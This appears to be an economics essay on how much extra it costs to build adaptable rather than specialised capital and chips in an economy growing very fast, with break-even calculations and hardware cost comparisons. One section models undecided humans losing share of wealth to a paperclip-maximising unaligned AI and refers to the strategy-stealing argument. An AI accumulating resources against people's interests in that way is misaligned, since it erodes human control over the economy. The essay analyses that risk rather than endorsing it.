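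All of this concerns the volume of output. A bottling plant that handles a summer surge in demand well still only fills bottles. To show a change of purpose, the graph would need different products on the horizontal axis, ordered from most to least similar to the one the plant was designed to make. The two curves would probably have similar shapes, but there is much less evidence about how far apart they are.

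### How large the premium is

The only direct figure for the cost of flexibility comes from a footnote by Ramey and Shapiro, who heard on a visit to a car assembly plant that the firm had paid "an extra 10 or 15 percent" for machine tools it could easily reconfigure. They add that even these tools would lose some value in a conversion unless the design happened to be perfectly flexible.

This is one remark about one unnamed plant. The firm presumably wanted to switch between car models, and tools that could also make hospital beds might cost far more. On the other hand, machine tools are only part of a factory's cost. If they made up 40% of it and nothing else had to change, a 10–15% premium on the tools would raise the total by only 4–6%.

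Economists have a better understanding of when a premium for flexibility is worth paying. *Investments in Flexible Production Capacity* (He and Pindyck, 1989) credits Melvyn Fuss and Daniel McFadden with the first study of the value of flexible plant design, in 1978. In the paper's model, a firm makes two products, such as large and small car engines. It can pay 10 a unit for equipment that makes only one of them, or 12 a unit for equipment that makes either. It can add equipment later but never sell any. Demand shifts unpredictably between the two products, for example because petrol prices change.

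| Yearly volatility of demand | Firm's net value with specialised equipment | Firm's net value with flexible equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.6 | 25.5 |
| 10% | 29.5 | 27.4 |
| 20% | 32.6 | 31.1 |
| 40% | 45.2 | 46.4 |

Both columns rise with volatility, partly because the firm can wait to see how demand develops before it buys more. If demand is certain, flexible equipment is a waste of money. At 20% volatility, it is worth buying only if the premium is less than about 7%. At 40%, it is worth buying even at the 20% premium in the table. He and Pindyck warn against generalising from these numbers, which depend on the demand and technology they assumed.

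People who haven't chosen their goals may face more uncertainty than a car maker does, so they might reasonably pay a higher premium. But the firm in this model isn't trying to grow as fast as possible.

### The premium under compounding

Suppose an economy of rigid machines doubles every year, which is a continuous growth rate g of about 0.69. If flexible machines cost a fraction p more and produce no more, the same savings buy fewer of them, and growth falls to

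g / (1 + p)

With p at 10%, growth falls to about 0.63 a year. If a flexible builder and a rigid builder start with equal stocks, then after T years the flexible builder has a fraction

exp(−g × T × p / (1 + p))

of the rigid builder's stock. After ten years, this is about 53%. A premium of 10% has cost the flexible builder almost half of the capital it could have had.

Now suppose that both have to convert everything. The rigid builder keeps 35% of its capital's value, the average for fixed assets in the bankruptcy appraisals. The flexible builder keeps 90%, which is an assumption. The two end up equal if the conversion comes after

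T = ln(0.90/0.35) × (1 + p) / (g × p)

years. With a 10% premium, T is about 15. If the conversion comes sooner, the flexible builder ends up richer, and if it comes later, the rigid builder does.

| Extra cost of flexible machines | Growth rate | Flexible builder's stock after 10 years, compared with rigid builder's | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.66 | 72% | 29 years |
| 10% | 0.63 | 53% | 15 years |
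| 15% | 0.60 | 40% | 10 years |
| 30% | 0.53 | 20% | 6 years |

The premium may be easier to think of as a delay. At a 10% premium, the flexible builder falls about one month further behind the rigid builder every year. It loses less in conversion, which is worth about 16 months of growth, so the two break even after 15 years. If rigid capital also took a year longer to convert, flexibility would be worth about 28 months and the break-even point would move to 26 years.

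Slow growth makes flexibility much cheaper. At 3% growth, with 6% of machines wearing out each year, the break-even for a 10% premium comes after about 115 years. A firm today can therefore pay for adaptable tools without worrying much about compounding. In an economy that doubles every year, doing so would be expensive.

The calculation also assumes that all the capital has to change use, though power stations and warehouses might not have to. After five years of yearly doubling, paying the 10% premium on everything is worthwhile only if more than 47% of the capital has to change use. After ten years, the threshold is 78%.

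### Building flexible capital late

Machines built early in a growth phase soon become a tiny part of the capital stock, so making them adaptable has little benefit. A better plan is to build rigid machines at first and switch to flexible designs shortly before people choose their goals. The logic is the same as in the turnpike theorem, where planners leave the fastest-growing path only near the end.

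Take the economy that doubles yearly, with a 10% premium. If it has 1 unit of rigid capital when it switches, then s years later it has exp(0.63s) units in total, all but 1 of them flexible. Had it never switched, it would have 2ˢ units. The value that survives conversion, as a share of what the rigid builder would have had beforehand, is therefore

(0.35 + 0.90 × (exp(0.63s) − 1)) / 2ˢ

| Years of flexible building before the choice | Share that survives |
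|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 15 | 35% |

The best time to switch to flexible capital is about three years before the choice. Switching then nearly doubles what survives, and the economy pays the premium for flexibility only during those years.

To do this, people need to know roughly when they will choose. Switching early is safer than switching late. People who switch three years before the expected date and then take five years longer to decide still keep 54%, but if events force them to choose just before they switch, they keep 35%. They could reduce this risk by setting the date themselves, for example by agreeing not to convert anything until three years after the switch, but a war or a sudden shortage could still force them to choose earlier.

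The machine makers must also be able to produce flexible designs when people ask for them. An economy that has made only rigid machines for decades may have no tested designs for flexible ones. Its AI systems would have to develop prototypes during the growth phase, which should take few resources compared with making the whole stock flexible.

With slower growth, people would have to switch much earlier, because new machines take longer to outnumber the old ones. At 3% growth and 6% depreciation, the best time to switch is about 23 years before the choice, which is further ahead than most governments or companies plan.

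People who can't predict the date could instead keep a small part of the capital flexible at all times. If flexible machines cost 10% more and make up a tenth of the stock, the average premium is 1%, and after ten years of yearly doubling the economy is about 7% smaller than a fully rigid one. If that tenth consists of general-purpose machine makers that can copy themselves, it can grow to the size of the whole old stock in a little over three years. The other nine tenths would still be rigid, but people would own some machines that could build what they want.

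### The advantage of fixed ends

If a paperclip maximiser finds rigid designs that suit both growth and paperclip production, it pays no premium for flexibility and loses nothing when it changes over. Undecided people keep 68% of their wealth even if they time their switch perfectly. If they and the maximiser had equal wealth beforehand, the people's share of the total would fall from half to about 40%.

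That loss would occur only once, whereas people who paid the premium throughout a long growth phase would keep losing share. Against the same rival, a 10% premium would reduce a half share to about 32% after ten years and 12% after thirty, including the small conversion loss at the end. A one-time advantage for unaligned AIs would fit Christiano's picture of strategy-stealing, but a permanent premium would not, because the two sides would grow at different rates.

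Fixed ends might also help in bargaining. He and Pindyck mention work by Xavier Vives and others on markets with only a few firms, where flexibility can be a disadvantage because a flexible firm is less able to commit to a level of output. A rival whose factories can make only paperclips is hard to pressure into making something else.

These figures probably exaggerate the advantage, since an agent can know its final goal without knowing which machines will be useful. The car maker in Ramey and Shapiro's footnote knew it wanted to make cars for a profit, but it paid extra for adaptable tools because it didn't know which cars would sell. A paperclip maximiser would also buy some flexibility, to deal with new inventions, shortages of materials and attacks by rivals. Undecided people would buy some for the same reasons, which would give them part of the flexibility they need. Their only disadvantage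 is the additional premium for machines that can serve different final goals.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggested treating strategy-stealing as a goal instead of an assumption. On that view, research into making adaptable machines cheaper would be useful, because a lower premium for adaptability reduces the rival's advantage.

### Whether general-purpose equipment is cheaper

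General-purpose equipment can cost less than specialised equipment, because manufacturers make more of it. Suppose a general chip costs $5,200, including its share of the design work. A specialised chip that does the same job costs $4,000 to make, plus $1 billion for the design. A buyer who needs 100,000 chips would pay $14,000 for each specialised one, so the general chip is cheaper. The specialised chip becomes cheaper when the buyer needs more than about 830,000.

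This benefit of volume helps undecided people today, but it would help less in a huge economy built by AI systems, which could make even a narrow design in enormous numbers. Some specialised AI chips are already used at large scale. Google designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) for the calculations in AI models, and the AI company Anthropic has committed to using more than a million of them, according to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026).

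Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published the first independent test of how cheaply the newest TPU on sale, the TPUv7, runs a language model. They ran the same model with 8-bit numbers on the TPUv7 and on two of Nvidia's more general processors, the B200 and B300. The results depend on how quickly each user needs answers.

| Service | Extra cost per token with a B200 | Extra cost per token with a B300 |
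|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens a second for each user | 50% | 96% |
| 100 tokens a second for each user | 23% | 52% |
| Typical answer complete in 20 seconds | 8% | 35% |

In these cases, buyers pay a premium for the more general chip. If all capital carried a 23% premium, the break-even would come after about 7 years in an economy that doubled yearly.

In the same test, however, the B200 was cheaper for answers that took about 30 seconds. Nvidia's larger systems, which divide the stages of answering between different chips, had an advantage of about 30% at medium speeds, although Google's outside customers did not yet have fully optimised software for working that way. Nvidia's chips also remain ahead with 4-bit numbers, which the TPUv7 cannot process directly. Google helped tune the software for the test, and the costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates.

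Part of the premium for general-purpose chips is Nvidia's profit. The Decoder cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a TPUv7 costs Google about 44% less over its life than a comparable Nvidia GB200 system. It also reported that OpenAI had saved about 30% on Nvidia chips merely because TPUs existed as an alternative, so Nvidia evidently had room to lower its prices. By Bernstein's figures, Nvidia's gross profit is about $29 of every $100 spent on an AI campus. If the same share applied to lifetime costs, which is a crude assumption, removing the profit would reduce $100 of GB200 costs to $71, compared with $56 for the TPU. That would close about two thirds of the gap, but the general-purpose chip would still cost 27% more. AI systems that made their own chips would pay only this remaining premium, or less if Google's costs also include its suppliers' profits.

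It is also unclear how much flexibility the extra money buys. TPUs can run many different AI models. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) said in November 2025 that the two best models in the world relied mainly on TPUs and Amazon's own AI chips. People who later wanted AI tutoring or medical advice could use either TPUs or Nvidia chips. Preparing the software for the first outside model in the 2026 test took hundreds of hours of engineering, which is a trivial expense for the owner of a million chips. The Nvidia chips are more useful for graphics and scientific simulation, although the GB300 is slow at double-precision arithmetic. Buyers can therefore pay the higher price and still not get the flexibility they later need.

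The difference between general and specialised chips is also small compared with the difference between generations. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found that early samples of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system did about five times as much work per dollar as the GB200 system when running one large language model. If chips keep improving at anything like this rate, owners will replace them within a few years whatever they decide about their goals, so an adaptable chip will have little time to earn back its extra cost. Adaptability should be worth more in buildings, power equipment and machine tools, which last much longer.

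### Chips built for a single model

The Canadian company Taalas has specialised much further. Its demonstration chip, the HC1, has Meta's Llama 3.1 8B language model built into its 53 billion transistors. According to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), users can change how much text the model considers at once and make small adjustments to its behaviour, but they cannot run a different model.

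*Taalas HC1* (Werner, 2026) reports Taalas's claim that the HC1 gives each user 16,960 tokens a second, compared with 353 from a B200. That is 48 times as fast, but it doesn't make each token 48 times cheaper, because a B200 serves many users at once. In the TPU comparison, a B200 processed 8,903 tokens a second in total with a model about 50 times larger. Taalas also says that the chip costs about a twentieth as much to build as one from Cerebras, another maker of fast AI chips, but had announced no selling price by March 2026. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who worked on the chip, says that storing the model in very imprecise numbers clearly reduced the quality of its answers.

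The saving from extreme specialisation is still unknown, but the chip maker AMD thinks it is worth pursuing. In August 2026, it agreed to buy Taalas and said it would combine Taalas's technology with its own general-purpose processors (AMD, 2026). A mixed system could run the most heavily used model on hard-wired chips and everything else on adaptable ones.

A hard-wired chip has no use once people stop wanting its model, but it may be cheap enough to throw away. If general chips cost twice as much as hard-wired ones for the same work, an owner could buy a set of hard-wired chips, scrap it, and buy a second set for the price of one general set. According to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), Taalas needs two months to turn a new model into a chip design. If the number of chips is doubling every year, factories will make as many in the next year as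 already exist, which would be enough to replace every hard-wired chip.

Each time the owner replaced hard-wired chips, they would lose a year's growth in computing. General chips at double the price would halve the rate of growth, so the owner would fall six months behind every year. Hard-wired chips are therefore better if people use each model for more than two years, which they seldom do at present. Llama 3.1 8B was about a year and a half old when the HC1 appeared, and much better models had already replaced it for most purposes.
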